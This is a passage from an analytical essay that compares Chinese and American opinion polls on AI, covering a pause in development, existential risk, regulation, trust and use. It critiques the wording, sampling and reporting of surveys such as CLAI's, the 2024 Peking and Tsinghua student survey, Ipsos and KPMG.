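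These objections have little in common. Someone who wants development and governance together takes the dangers seriously, and may want much the same safety work as the letter's signatories did, while someone who thinks large models are a dead end has no reason to fear them. The combined 60% who opposed or doubted the pause therefore did not necessarily think AI was safe.

People outside China also doubted that a pause was feasible. Cao (2023), an article in the *Global Times*, quoted Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer of the American company Meta, as calling the letter unrealistic and ineffective. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also doubted that a pause would solve the problem. The article appeared a few days after the poll closed and also quoted supporters of the letter.

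### Optimism about large models

Respondents were much less divided about the models themselves. When asked about continuing to research and use large AI models, 86.04% expected a very or somewhat positive effect on society, and 84.1% expected one on themselves.

Many supporters of a pause must have been among these optimists. Only 79 people did not say they expected a positive effect on society, so by the same arithmetic as for the 2021 survey, at least 108 of the 187 who wanted a pause (58%) did expect one. Like the majority in 2021 who wanted strong AI built, they combined hope with caution, which this time meant a specific demand to wait.

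### Compulsory rules

CLAI also asked whether an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large AI model used in social services, by which it probably meant services to the general public. In total, 514 people (90.81%) said yes. Support was 93.22% among AI and machine-learning researchers who did not work on large models, and 81.43% among practitioners who did. Even among the 173 people who opposed the pause, 82.66% supported a mandatory framework.

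CLAI calls this a consensus and infers that opponents of the pause saw such a framework as the key to solving the problem. That inference goes too far, because respondents could support a framework without considering it the key, and they did not have to choose between rules and other measures. The letter asked for both a pause and new regulation.

The question was also very easy to agree with. It mentioned no drawbacks, such as slower products or higher prices, and did not specify what the framework would contain, who would write it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. It combined ethics, safety and governance, although the Pew Research Center recommends asking about one thing at a time. A respondent who wanted chatbots to stop insulting people and one who wanted outside inspectors in every laboratory would both have answered yes. Concordia AI's general complaint that Chinese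 surveys often lack precise questions, quoted in *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), fits this poll well.

Agreeing did not mean departing from official policy either. On 11 April, a week after the poll closed, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI. Shen reports that Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University summed them up as requiring reliable data sources, notice to users when content is AI-generated, and liability for harm. Respondents could not have read the draft, but the government was clearly willing to consider compulsory rules.

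CLAI could have asked a harder question that included a drawback of regulation, such as whether a Chinese company should have to wait six months to release a model while outside experts tested it, even if foreign competitors did not wait. Some of the 514 would probably have said no, and the number who still said yes would be a better measure of how much people wanted regulation.

The result still has some value, because the question separated respondents to some extent. Of the pause's opponents, 83% backed the rules, compared with 94% of everyone else. Opponents made up 30 of the 52 people who did not back the rules. The difference would probably be smaller if respondents had simply been agreeing with anything that sounded responsible.

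The comments are more persuasive than the 90.81%, because people who volunteer ideas evidently care more about them than people who merely tick "yes". CLAI did not ask for policy suggestions, but many respondents made them anyway, calling for stronger supervision, legal standards against misuse, more research on ethics, and an end to the kind of competition that leads to monopoly and secrecy. CLAI again gives no count.

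The two questions still covered very different things. The rules would apply to models already in use, while the letter called for a halt to training new ones. A laboratory could train a system far more powerful than GPT-4, keep it out of public services and never come under the framework that nine in ten respondents supported. Only the question on the pause addressed the fear that a system could escape human control before its developers release it, and respondents split three ways on that question.

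## The 2024 survey of students at Peking and Tsinghua universities

A year after CLAI's poll on the open letter, Corvino and Li asked students at China's two most prestigious universities nine questions. This time opponents of a six-month pause clearly outnumbered supporters. Four in five students expected AI to do more good than harm, and about one in six saw it as a threat to the human race. In the 2021 survey, two-thirds of respondents said strong AI posed an existential risk. Differences between the questions, rather than a drop in fear of AI, could account for most or all of the gap.

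### Who answered

Corvino and Li ran the survey from 18 to 20 April 2024. They recruited through the universities' student-only forums, called Treehole (树洞), and paid each participant a random amount between 3 and 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80). They received 1,028 valid answers, split almost equally between the two universities.

The payments probably improved the sample, because people who answer a questionnaire about AI without being paid tend to care about AI, while a few yuan may also attract students who have no interest in it.

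Corvino and Li describe comparing their sample with the student population only by gender. Men made up 59.73% of the sample. Neither university publishes its gender ratio, so the researchers used departmental announcements, blog posts and similar sources to estimate it at about 60 men to 40 women, and left the answers unweighted. They don't describe checking fields of study, although having too many engineers in the sample could be just as misleading as having too many men.

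The researchers took most of their questions from American polls, mainly one by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023), so that they could compare opinion in the two countries.

### The answers

| Statement or question | Agree | Neutral or uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months | 35.16% | 21% | 43.29% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12.46% | 7.49% |
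| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.32% | 18.97% | 63.71% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 17.51% | 32.59% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 8.65% | 6.03% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 25.68% | 13.62% | 60.7% |

The article's opening summary gives 31% for regulation and 7% for doubts about safety without cooperation. These figures contradict the detailed results and appear to be 85.31% and 60.7% with the digits before the decimal point missing.

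Of the students surveyed, 35.16% supported a pause and only 17.32% saw AI as a threat to the human race, so at least half of the supporters did not report seeing that threat and presumably had other reasons. Half the students thought AI would become more intelligent than humans, but nearly two-thirds of them, at a minimum, did not say it threatened humanity.

Students at Tsinghua, the more science-focused of the two universities, were less likely than those at Peking University to expect AI to surpass human intelligence, and they reported knowing more about AI. Men were more likely than women to expect more good than harm from AI (82.9% compared with 75.8%). In a random sample of this size, that gap would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is probably not due to chance.

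The 85.3% support for regulation has the same weakness as CLAI's 90.81% for compulsory rules: neither question mentioned any drawbacks. Corvino and Li also deliberately did not specify which agency would regulate AI. Monmouth University (2023), by contrast, asked Americans about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and 55% were in favour. Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question three months later and estimated support at 70%.

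In the survey, 60.7% of students disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation" between China and the United States, and Corvino and Li conclude that students consider such cooperation necessary for safe AI. But a student who expects AI to be dangerous whatever the two governments do would also disagree with the statement, so the share who think cooperation would help may be well below 60.7%. Corvino and Li compare the result with an American poll in which 59% supported a US–Chinese ban on AI in drone warfare. That question was about one specific agreement, so the similar percentage is a coincidence.

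At least 40% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm but also disagreed that it would be developed safely without cooperation.

### Last among causes of extinction, second among the dangers of AI

Two of the nine questions asked students to rank a list, and the answers seem to conflict. When students ranked the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people want) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the dangers of AI by how concerning they were, existential risk received the second-most first choices, after surveillance and loss of privacy at 26.64%.

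The two rankings are compatible because the first list compared causes of human extinction and the second compared risks from AI. Suppose a student puts the chance of extinction this century at 3% from nuclear war, 2% from a pandemic, 1.5% from climate change, 1.2% from a natural disaster and 1% from misaligned AI. She would rank AI last on the first list. She could still reasonably rank extinction first on the second, where the alternatives to a 1% chance that everybody dies are false news, biased algorithms and widespread surveillance.

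The first question was also about what was likely and the second about what was concerning, and people can be very concerned about something unlikely if it is bad enough. "Existential risk" is also broader than "misaligned AI". If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, that would be an existential risk from AI on the second list, but a student answering the first question would probably classify it as a pandemic.

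A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the causes are. AI could have come last by a wide margin or a narrow one, and a student who thinks all five causes are absurd still has to rank them.

The first choices on the second list give a rough idea of how many students put extinction first. Corvino and Li name seven dangers. If those were all the options, the six below surveillance shared 73.36% of first choices, and existential risk, the largest of the six, must have had at least a sixth of that, or 12.2%. It had less than surveillance's 26.64%, so between 12% and 27% of students chose it as the most concerning danger of AI. The 17.32% who saw a threat to the human race fall within that range.

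Students were also more divided on existential risk than on misinformation. More students ranked existential risk first, but misinformation ranked higher when Corvino and Li combined all the rankings, so many students must have put existential risk near the bottom.

### A question about worry, reported as agreement

Students answered a question about how worried they were that AI might one day endanger humanity. Corvino and Li report that 17.32% "agreed or strongly agreed" with the possibility of an extinction-level threat. Agreement doesn't fit a question about how worried someone is, so either the answer options did not match the question or they changed degrees of worry into degrees of agreement when they wrote up the results.

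A student might agree that AI could eventually threaten humanity without being worried about it, perhaps because they think it unlikely or expect it to happen long after they die. Rethink Priorities criticised the pollster YouGov for similar reasons. When people say they are "concerned" about extinction, they may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they feel anxious about it.

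It is also unclear how Corvino and Li counted students who were slightly worried. On a separate question about daily life, they put students who were "somewhat or not at all worried" in one group (49.12%), separate from the 31.2% who reported concern. If they did the same here, the 63.71% who supposedly saw no threat include students who were slightly worried.

The choice of which answers count as "worried" could make a large difference to the result. Corvino and Li say that their wording closely follows YouGov's, but it is much closer to a question that Monmouth University put to 805 American adults in January 2023. Both questions asked how worried people were and contained the phrase "could eventually pose a threat". In the Monmouth poll, 25% were very worried and another 30% were somewhat worried, so Monmouth could truthfully have reported either 25% or 55% as worried, depending on whether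 it included the second group.

Corvino and Li compare their 17.32% with YouGov's finding that 17% of Americans thought extinction from AI very likely and 27% somewhat likely, but their figure measures worry, while YouGov's measures perceived likelihood. On the question about daily life, which used Rethink Priorities' exact wording, the students were at least as worried as Americans. Nearly a third reported concern, while Rethink Priorities estimated that 28% of American adults worried at least a fair amount.

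### Why 17% and 68% need not contradict each other

The figures of 68.41% in 2021 and 17.32% in 2024 differ by 51 percentage points. American pollsters found an equally large gap in early 2023 when they asked the same public different questions.

| Poll of American adults, 2023 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January | Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 55% |
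| YouGov, April | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, April | Very or somewhat likely that AI will end the human race | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | At least moderately likely that AI will cause extinction within 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | At least moderately likely that AI will cause extinction within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | AI is the single most likely cause of extinction | 4% |

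Five of these six figures come from the same month. The pollsters used different samples, which explains some of the variation, but not a tenfold difference in how worried Americans appear to be. Someone who thinks extinction is somewhat likely at some point in the next thousand years would be counted in the 44% but probably not in the 9%.

The two Chinese surveys also asked about different things. Zeng and Sun's respondents judged strong AI, which by definition matches or surpasses humans, and they could call it dangerous without believing that anyone would build it. The students were asked how worried they were about "machines with AI", and a student who expects machines to remain less intelligent than people has little reason to worry. Only half the students thought AI would surpass human intelligence. If all the worried students were in that half, about 35% of it was worried, which is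 twice the headline figure but still only about half of 68%.

The answer options also differed. Zeng and Sun reported whether people thought there was a risk, while nearly a fifth of the students gave a neutral or uncertain answer. If all of those students had said yes when pressed, the share saying yes would have been 36%.

Neither explanation accounts for the gap alone, but together they could. If all the worried and all the neutral students were among the half who expected AI to surpass humans, they would make up 73% of that half. This assumption is extreme, and the 73% is not an estimate, but it shows that the students' answers are compatible with a large majority of that half accepting that such AI carries some risk. Students can also accept that a risk exists without worrying about it, as the student with the 1% estimate might.

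The respondents were also very different, though it isn't obvious whether this raised or lowered the result. In 2021, people who did not work in AI were more likely to see an existential risk, so one might have expected a general student body to be more worried than Zeng and Sun's sample. The effect of age is also unclear, because American polls conflict. YouGov found that 60% of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Less than three months earlier, Monmouth University had found that 46% of adults under 35 were worried, compared with 61% of those aged 55 and over.

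Opinion itself may also have changed. The students had lived with ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals for a year or more, and familiarity may have made such machines seem less frightening. In the United States, where Monmouth repeated its question word for word, worry rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023. No Chinese pollster has repeated the 2021 question, so the two surveys don't reliably show whether fear in China rose or fell.

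### The two Chinese questions on a pause

In CLAI's April 2023 poll, 33.04% favoured some kind of pause and 30.57% opposed one. A year later, 35.16% were in favour and 43.29% against. Support seems to have changed little while opposition grew by about 13 points.

The missing option probably explains most of that growth. CLAI included the answer that a pause would not work, and 29.51% chose it. The students could only agree, disagree or remain neutral, so many who thought a pause desirable but unworkable presumably disagreed. The total share who did not back a pause was 67% in 2023 and 65% in 2024.

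Support for a pause was 2 points higher among the students (35.16%) than among CLAI's 2023 respondents (33.04%), but two random samples of these sizes would have a margin of error of 5 points on that difference. The 2023 figure combines the 27.39% who backed the letter's own proposal with the 5.65% who chose a pause on all large-model research. Comparing the students with only the first group would be misleading, because their question did not mention GPT-4, which arguably puts it closer to the broader pause.

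The word "worldwide" in Corvino and Li's question could have raised or lowered support for a pause. A student who feared that China would fall behind might accept a pause that also bound American laboratories, while another might think a worldwide pause was unrealistic. By April 2024, the letter was no longer news, and the six months it had asked for had passed without a pause.

The students' answers differ from CLAI's in one respect. Neither side had a meaningful lead in CLAI's 2023 survey, but among the students in 2024, opponents of a worldwide pause led by 8.1 points. In a random sample, the margin of error for that gap would be 5.4 points. If the students who answered are typical of their universities, more students there opposed a pause than supported one.

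### How Americans answered in 2023

Americans were much more favourable to a pause. When YouGov first polled 20,810 adults in the days after the letter appeared, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% opposed it. YouGov had told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter because of "profound risks to society and humanity".

Critics thought that the wording and the order of the questions might have influenced people, so YouGov tried again from 7 to 11 April with 1,000 citizens, whom it divided at random among three versions:

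| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The bare question, with no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The original wording, with the signatories' fears | 61% | 19% |
| The original wording plus the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

Each version went to only about 333 people, so these differences are well within the margin of error. The critics replied that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits, but this seems to have changed few minds.

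Rethink Priorities worded the question even more neutrally, saying only that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed. It surveyed 2,444 people online, weighted the responses to match the population, and estimated that 51% of American adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral.

That is the best comparison for the students, because almost the same share of them, 21%, took the middle position. Americans who took a side favoured a pause by two to one, while the students opposed it by 43% to 35%. Differences in wording can't easily explain a gap that large.

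Differences between the people surveyed might explain part of the gap. The students were young and mostly male. In the American estimates, opposition to a pause was about one and a half times as common among men as among women, and the oldest adults were the most supportive. But supporters outnumbered opponents in every group that Rethink Priorities examined. Students at elite universities may also differ from the general public in any country. Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 were much less likely than American voters to call preventing extinction from AI a global priority. Asking American students the same question about a pause would be a fairer test, but nobody seems to have done so.

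Optimism is a more promising explanation. Rethink Priorities found that people who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. In its survey, 48% of American adults expected this, while 80% of the Chinese students did in theirs. The American figure depends heavily on wording, however. Only 9% expected more good than harm in a Monmouth University poll that described AI as computers "able to think for themselves" and offered "about equal amounts of harm and good" as an answer, which 46% chose.

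Like the students, Rethink Priorities' American respondents ranked AI last among the possible causes of human extinction. 4% chose it as the most likely cause, compared with 42% for nuclear war. The students' ranking alone therefore doesn't show that people in China are unusually relaxed about AI.

### American opinion in 2025 and 2026

Americans generally preferred slower AI development by the end of 2023, and still do. A 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported that 63% said in a September 2023 poll for the same institute that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence.

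In December 2025, Fox News found that eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In May 2026, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that in a late September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The poll surveyed 2,140 adults, according to the Russian news agency Interfax (2026).

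None of these questions is about a halt, and many people who want AI development to slow down don't want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Respondents who want both a slowdown and an American lead may want China to slow down more than the United States.

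The polling firm Public First asked a question closer to the letter's proposal in a survey for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September 2026, with more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries. Respondents chose between pausing further development to reduce the risks, because AI was already good enough, and continuing it to gain significant benefits. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* puts support for a pause at between 45% in Germany and 51% in Britain, with the United States in between. Nearly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Among 2024 Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue, according to the Ukrainian-language outlet Irtafax (2026).

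Support of about half is lower than the 57% to 69% that YouGov found in 2023, but the two polls asked different questions, so the drop doesn't mean that Americans had become keener on rapid progress. YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI, while Public First set no time limit and reminded people of the benefits they would give up.

### Chinese polls since 2024

No published poll since April 2024 appears to have asked people in China about a pause in AI development, a slowdown or a ban on superintelligence, although a small Chinese-language poll could easily have escaped notice. The students' answers are therefore the most recent, and they predate more than two years of rapid progress in AI. Any differences between them and the American polls of 2026 may reflect the gap in time as well as the difference in country.

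The closest thing to a newer result is an online survey that the German engineering company Bosch (2026) commissioned in seven countries in August and September 2025. One question was whether we should slow down technological progress until we better understand its consequences. Just under half of the 2,002 Chinese respondents said yes, compared with 72% in India and over 60% in the United States. In its English press release, Bosch described the 57% average across the seven countries as a wish for a "pause button".

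The Chinese respondents were aged 18 to 59 and lived in the country's largest and most developed cities, so they don't represent the whole population, though they are a much broader group than students at two universities. The question was about technology in general, so someone who said yes might have been thinking of humanoid robots or climate engineering, which appeared elsewhere in the questionnaire. It was also easy to agree with, since few people will argue against understanding the consequences. Chinese respondents were unusually reluctant to name any technology, including AI, as a major threat to society, so many of those who wanted to slow down were probably expressing ordinary caution.

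## International polls on benefits, drawbacks and trust

Large international polls consistently find people in China hopeful about AI. In Ipsos's 2026 annual survey, 85% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% of Americans.

Other organisations have found large gaps between the two countries, but they measured different things, such as trust, everyday use, or whether AI's benefits exceed its risks. Journalists often quote a result about one of these as if it were about another. None of the polls appears to have asked whether AI could cause human extinction or whether its development should pause.

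### The Ipsos series

Ipsos began the series in November and December 2021 with an online survey of 19,504 people aged 16 to 74 in 28 countries. Respondents read that AI "refers to computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence". They then said how much they agreed with eight statements, including "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks".

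In Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), 78% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, the largest share in any of the 28 countries surveyed. The average was 52%, and the American share was 35%. Chinese respondents were also much more likely than Americans to say that such products made their lives easier (87% compared with 41%), and less likely to say that the products made them nervous (30% compared with 52%). ChatGPT came out about a year after the survey, so it can't have caused the gap between the two countries.

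Later editions also asked whether AI products and services made people excited. The Chinese results are:

| Fieldwork | More benefits than drawbacks | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 78% | Not asked | 30% |
| April–May 2024 | – | 80% | – |
| March–April 2025 | About 87% | 84% | Below 50% |
| March–April 2026 | 85% | 83% | – |

The 80% comes from Ipsos' *Friend and foe?* (2024), which ranks China first in Asia for excitement that year. For the 2026 edition, Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries from 20 March to 3 April, an average of about 735 per country. Malay Mail (2026) reports that 33% of Americans were excited, 50 percentage points lower than in China.

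The share of Chinese respondents who agreed that AI's benefits exceed its drawbacks rose by 7 percentage points between late 2021 and 2026. If Ipsos had drawn random samples of 1,000 people each time, the margin of error for that change would be about 3 points, so the rise is probably not due to chance. The 2-point dip after 2025 is too small to distinguish from chance.

These samples don't represent all Chinese adults. Ipsos warned in 2022 that its online respondents in mainland China and eleven other countries tended to be more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. The United States was not on that list, so the skew mainly affects the Chinese side of the comparison.

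### The figure in Stanford's AI Index

*Boarding China's Last Bus* (Qian, 2026), an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, cites Stanford University's AI Index for the finding that more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful. The figure is correct, but it comes from an Ipsos poll that Stanford included in the index, its yearly compilation of other people's data.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on the Ipsos survey of 21 March to 4 April 2025, which covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. It reports that the share of Chinese respondents who agreed with the statement on benefits and drawbacks was 9 percentage points higher than in 2022. Added to the first edition's 78%, this gives 87%, which fits Qian's "more than 85%".

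"Ipsos, 85%" and "Stanford, more than 85%" therefore come from the same series, and listing them as two pieces of evidence counts it twice. 凤凰网's *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, credits a "Stanford survey" in its headline for the finding that 84% of Chinese respondents and 38% of Americans were excited about AI, but those are also Ipsos figures, from 2025.

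According to a footnote in the AI Index, Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for 2025 and may not have included them in its published reports, which makes them harder to check. But Ipsos found almost the same level of excitement in 2024 and 2026, so there is little reason to doubt the 84%.

The American figures are also easy to mix up. In 2025, 38% of Americans were excited. In 2026, 38% saw more benefits than drawbacks, while the share who were excited had fallen to 33%.

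### Where the 69% comes from

On 6 September 2026, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?*, a short item reporting that 69% of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. It attributes the figure to "a recent survey" that it doesn't name.

The same figure had appeared six months earlier in a *New York Times* article by Vivian Wang. New Savanna's blog post *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes the passage, which attributes the figure to a survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG and reports that 35% of Americans gave the same answer. Xinhua almost certainly used that survey, since the number and the question match.

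If so, the "recent" answers were about 20 months old when Xinhua published them. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The University of Melbourne researchers, partly funded by KPMG, surveyed between 1,001 and 1,098 people in each country, using panels that they tried to match to the adult population by age, gender and region.

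The 69% is lower than the Ipsos figures largely because Gillespie and colleagues counted people who thought the benefits and risks were balanced as a separate group. In University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), a summary of the Chinese results, only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. That leaves about 21% in the middle:

| View | China | All 47 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 69% | 42% |
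| Balanced | About 21% | 26% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 10% | 32% |

Excluding the middle group, 69 of every 79 Chinese respondents (87%) favoured the benefits, the same percentage as in the Ipsos survey a few months later. The exact match is luck, but the similarity suggests that the two polls measured much the same opinion and classified the answers differently.

Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that there are more benefits than drawbacks. Someone who thinks the two are equal ought to disagree, but people without a firm view often agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. The wording probably led Ipsos to count some undecided people as optimists.

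The two questions also differ in subject and wording. Ipsos asked about products and services, and used the word "drawbacks", which suggests the everyday faults of a chatbot or a delivery robot, whereas "risks" suggests harm that hasn't happened yet. A respondent could find more benefits than drawbacks in the AI on their phone and still think that AI as a whole carries risks at least as large as its benefits.

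The Chinese summary also gives 69% as the share who thought current safeguards were sufficient, which was a separate question. This compares with 43% across all 47 countries who thought current laws were adequate.

In the KPMG study, 63% of Chinese respondents said that AI regulation was required, whereas CLAI's 2023 poll and the 2024 student survey both found support above 85%. The samples and wording differ, so the gap doesn't show that support fell. But it is a reason to doubt that nine in ten Chinese adults would back regulation however the question was worded.

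### What respondents mean by trust

Qian also cites the KPMG study's findings that 73% of Chinese respondents are willing to trust AI and 88% use it intentionally. Both figures are for employees at work, and the 73% are those willing to rely on the output of AI systems in their jobs and share information with them. Among the Chinese public as a whole, 68% were willing to trust AI.

Far more people, 92%, said they accepted or approved of AI, so at least 24% of the sample accepted AI without being willing to trust it. Even low acceptance counts towards the 92%, and Gillespie and colleagues note that most people across the 47 countries reported only low or moderate levels.

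Trust was even higher in a November 2025 poll by Edelman, an American public relations firm. *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025) reports that 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States.

Another Edelman survey, cited by 凤凰网, put trust in AI at 72% in China and again at 32% in the United States. The two Edelman figures for China differ by 15 points. Opinion may have shifted, or Edelman may have changed its question or its Chinese sample. It is safer to say that Chinese trust was at least twice the American level in both polls than to rely on either percentage.

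In Ipsos's 2026 survey, 79% of Chinese respondents said they did not always trust AI tools but used them anyway. This was the highest share among the Asia-Pacific markets compared in Ipsos (2026). Australia had the lowest, at 52%.

The 79% and Edelman's 87% can both be accurate, because the same person could tell Edelman that they trust AI and tell Ipsos that they don't always trust it. For example, a translator might rely on AI for menus and emails but check every line of a contract because the AI once left out a "not".

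The Ipsos statement also combines two claims, that the respondent has doubts about AI and that they use it. Someone who distrusts AI so much that they never use it should disagree, and so should someone who believes everything a chatbot writes. China may lead on this measure partly because so many people there use AI, and not because they are unusually suspicious of it.

### Weekly use

The most recent figures on use come from a report on Chinese consumer AI published by Morgan Stanley, an American investment bank, on 15 September 2026. In its survey, 80% of Chinese respondents used AI for personal purposes at least once a week, compared with 54% of Americans. Bao (2026), writing for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that the Chinese share had been 75% two months earlier. Weekly use at work was 77% in China and about 54% in the United States.

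Morgan Stanley surveyed 2,000 Chinese people aged 18 to 59 in cities commonly ranked from first tier, such as Beijing and Shanghai, to fourth tier, which are much smaller. According to Xataka's *Hay una guerra que China ya le está ganando a EEUU*, the result may not match use among the general population.

The difference could be large. According to Morgan Stanley's report, China had about 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, roughly 43% of its 1.4 billion people, up from 249 million users a year before. Part of the gap between 43% and 80% arises because the bank didn't survey children and older people, and the number of users must have grown since December. But the survey also left out the countryside, where use is probably lower.

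Use is a poor measure of enthusiasm. Morgan Stanley attributes China's lead in AI use partly to companies building AI into shopping, messaging and payment apps that people already have, so they can use it without looking for it or downloading anything. An office worker may also use AI every day because her employer expects it, even if she dislikes it.

### Excitement and nervousness together

The distance between China and the United States depends a good deal on what the pollster measured:

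| Measure | Pollster and date of poll or report | China | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Edelman, November 2025 | 87% | 32% | 55 points |
| Excited by AI products and services | Ipsos, March–April 2026 | 83% | 33% | 50 points |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Ipsos, March–April 2026 | 85% | 38% | 47 points |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | KPMG and University of Melbourne, November 2024–January 2025 | 69% | 35% | 34 points |
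| Weekly personal use | Morgan Stanley, September 2026 | 80% | 54% | 26 points |

Americans use AI far more than they like it. In China, use, trust and excitement are all at about the same level.

None of these rows measures worry. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness in separate statements, so respondents can agree with both, and many do. In India, 79% were excited and 63% were nervous in 2026. Those figures add up to 142%, so at least 42% of Indian respondents must have been both. The translator in Wuhan, for example, might be glad to finish a day's work by lunchtime but afraid that his clients will soon manage without him.

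Figures for nervousness in China are scarcer than those for excitement. In late 2021, 30% of Chinese respondents were nervous, well below the average of 39%. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 China had nervousness below 50% and one of the two highest levels of excitement. Ipsos describes India and Thailand, where 61% were nervous, as much more nervous in 2026 than China, Indonesia and South Korea. The Chinese public therefore seems calmer than most.

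The KPMG study found more worry because it measured concern about negative outcomes. In China, 67% were concerned, and 51% had experienced or seen such outcomes. Since 69% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, at least 36% of the sample held both views. Only 10% thought the risks were greater, so at least 57% were concerned but did not think the risks outweighed the benefits.

CLAI's surveys found a similar mixture of hope and worry, and the international polls show that it is not limited to people who answer an AI ethics group's surveys.

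### No questions about extinction

Reporters have sometimes used these polls as evidence that people in China don't fear an AI catastrophe. 24ur, a Slovenian news site summarising a CNN report, contrasts American calls to slow AI down because of the threat to humanity with a far less worried Chinese public, then cites the Ipsos figures of 83% and 33%. Wang's *New York Times* article, "Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?", introduces the KPMG figures.

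But being excited by AI products doesn't show whether a person thinks a future system might kill everyone. In its first survey, Ipsos asked how AI would affect thirteen areas of life for respondents and their families, which included shopping, transport, income and legal rights but not human survival.

Gillespie and colleagues asked about a wider range of harms, including job loss, false information, cyberattacks, loss of privacy, loss of human contact, bias and damage to the environment. Chinese respondents most often reported inaccurate output, which 62% had experienced or observed. When they weighed benefits against risks, they were probably thinking of wrong answers more than of human extinction.

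The polls are still weak evidence about extreme fears. If most people in China expected AI to end humanity soon, it is hard to believe that 69% would say the benefits outweighed the risks. However, every percentage in these polls is consistent with a fear that catastrophe is possible but unlikely, and with support for a six-month pause.

### How an online panel can overstate a national figure

A panel of well-educated city dwellers will exaggerate a country's optimism about AI if educated and urban people view AI more favorably than others do. In the first Ipsos survey, 59% of highly educated respondents across the 28 countries saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 45% of those with little education.

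Suppose a pollster surveys an imaginary country through an online panel, with these results:

| Group | Share of adults | Share of panel | See more benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| City dwellers with a degree | 20% | 65% | 90% |
| City dwellers without a degree | 45% | 30% | 75% |
| People in the countryside | 35% | 5% | 60% |

To find the panel's result, multiply each group's share of the panel by its level of agreement and add the products:

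0.65 × 90% + 0.30 × 75% + 0.05 × 60% = 84%

The same calculation with each group's share of the adult population gives the true national figure:

0.20 × 90% + 0.45 × 75% + 0.35 × 60% ≈ 73%

The poll's result is 11 points too high even though everyone answered honestly. A panel with exactly the right mix of ages and sexes could still produce this error.

The pollster could weight the answers by schooling and place of residence, which would mean counting each person from the countryside seven times. Weighting works only if villagers who join online panels have the same views as other villagers. If 75% of the villagers on the panel saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 60% of all villagers, the weighted result would be 78%, still 5 points too high.

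An error of this size would matter in determining whether 70% or 85% of Chinese adults are optimistic, but it would be far too small to remove the gap with the United States. In 2026, 85% of Ipsos's Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks. If people like them make up at least 45% of Chinese adults, the national figure must be above the American 38% even if nobody else in China agrees. If they make up only a third, fewer than 15% of the remaining adults would have to agree for China to fall behind.

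In the KPMG study, Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies, a group in which they include China, trusted AI more and were more positive about it than people in advanced economies, even after controlling for age and education. An excess of young graduates among respondents therefore can't explain the whole difference. The researchers could not correct in the same way for people who never join online panels.

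### Ding's objection to the "enthusiasm gap"

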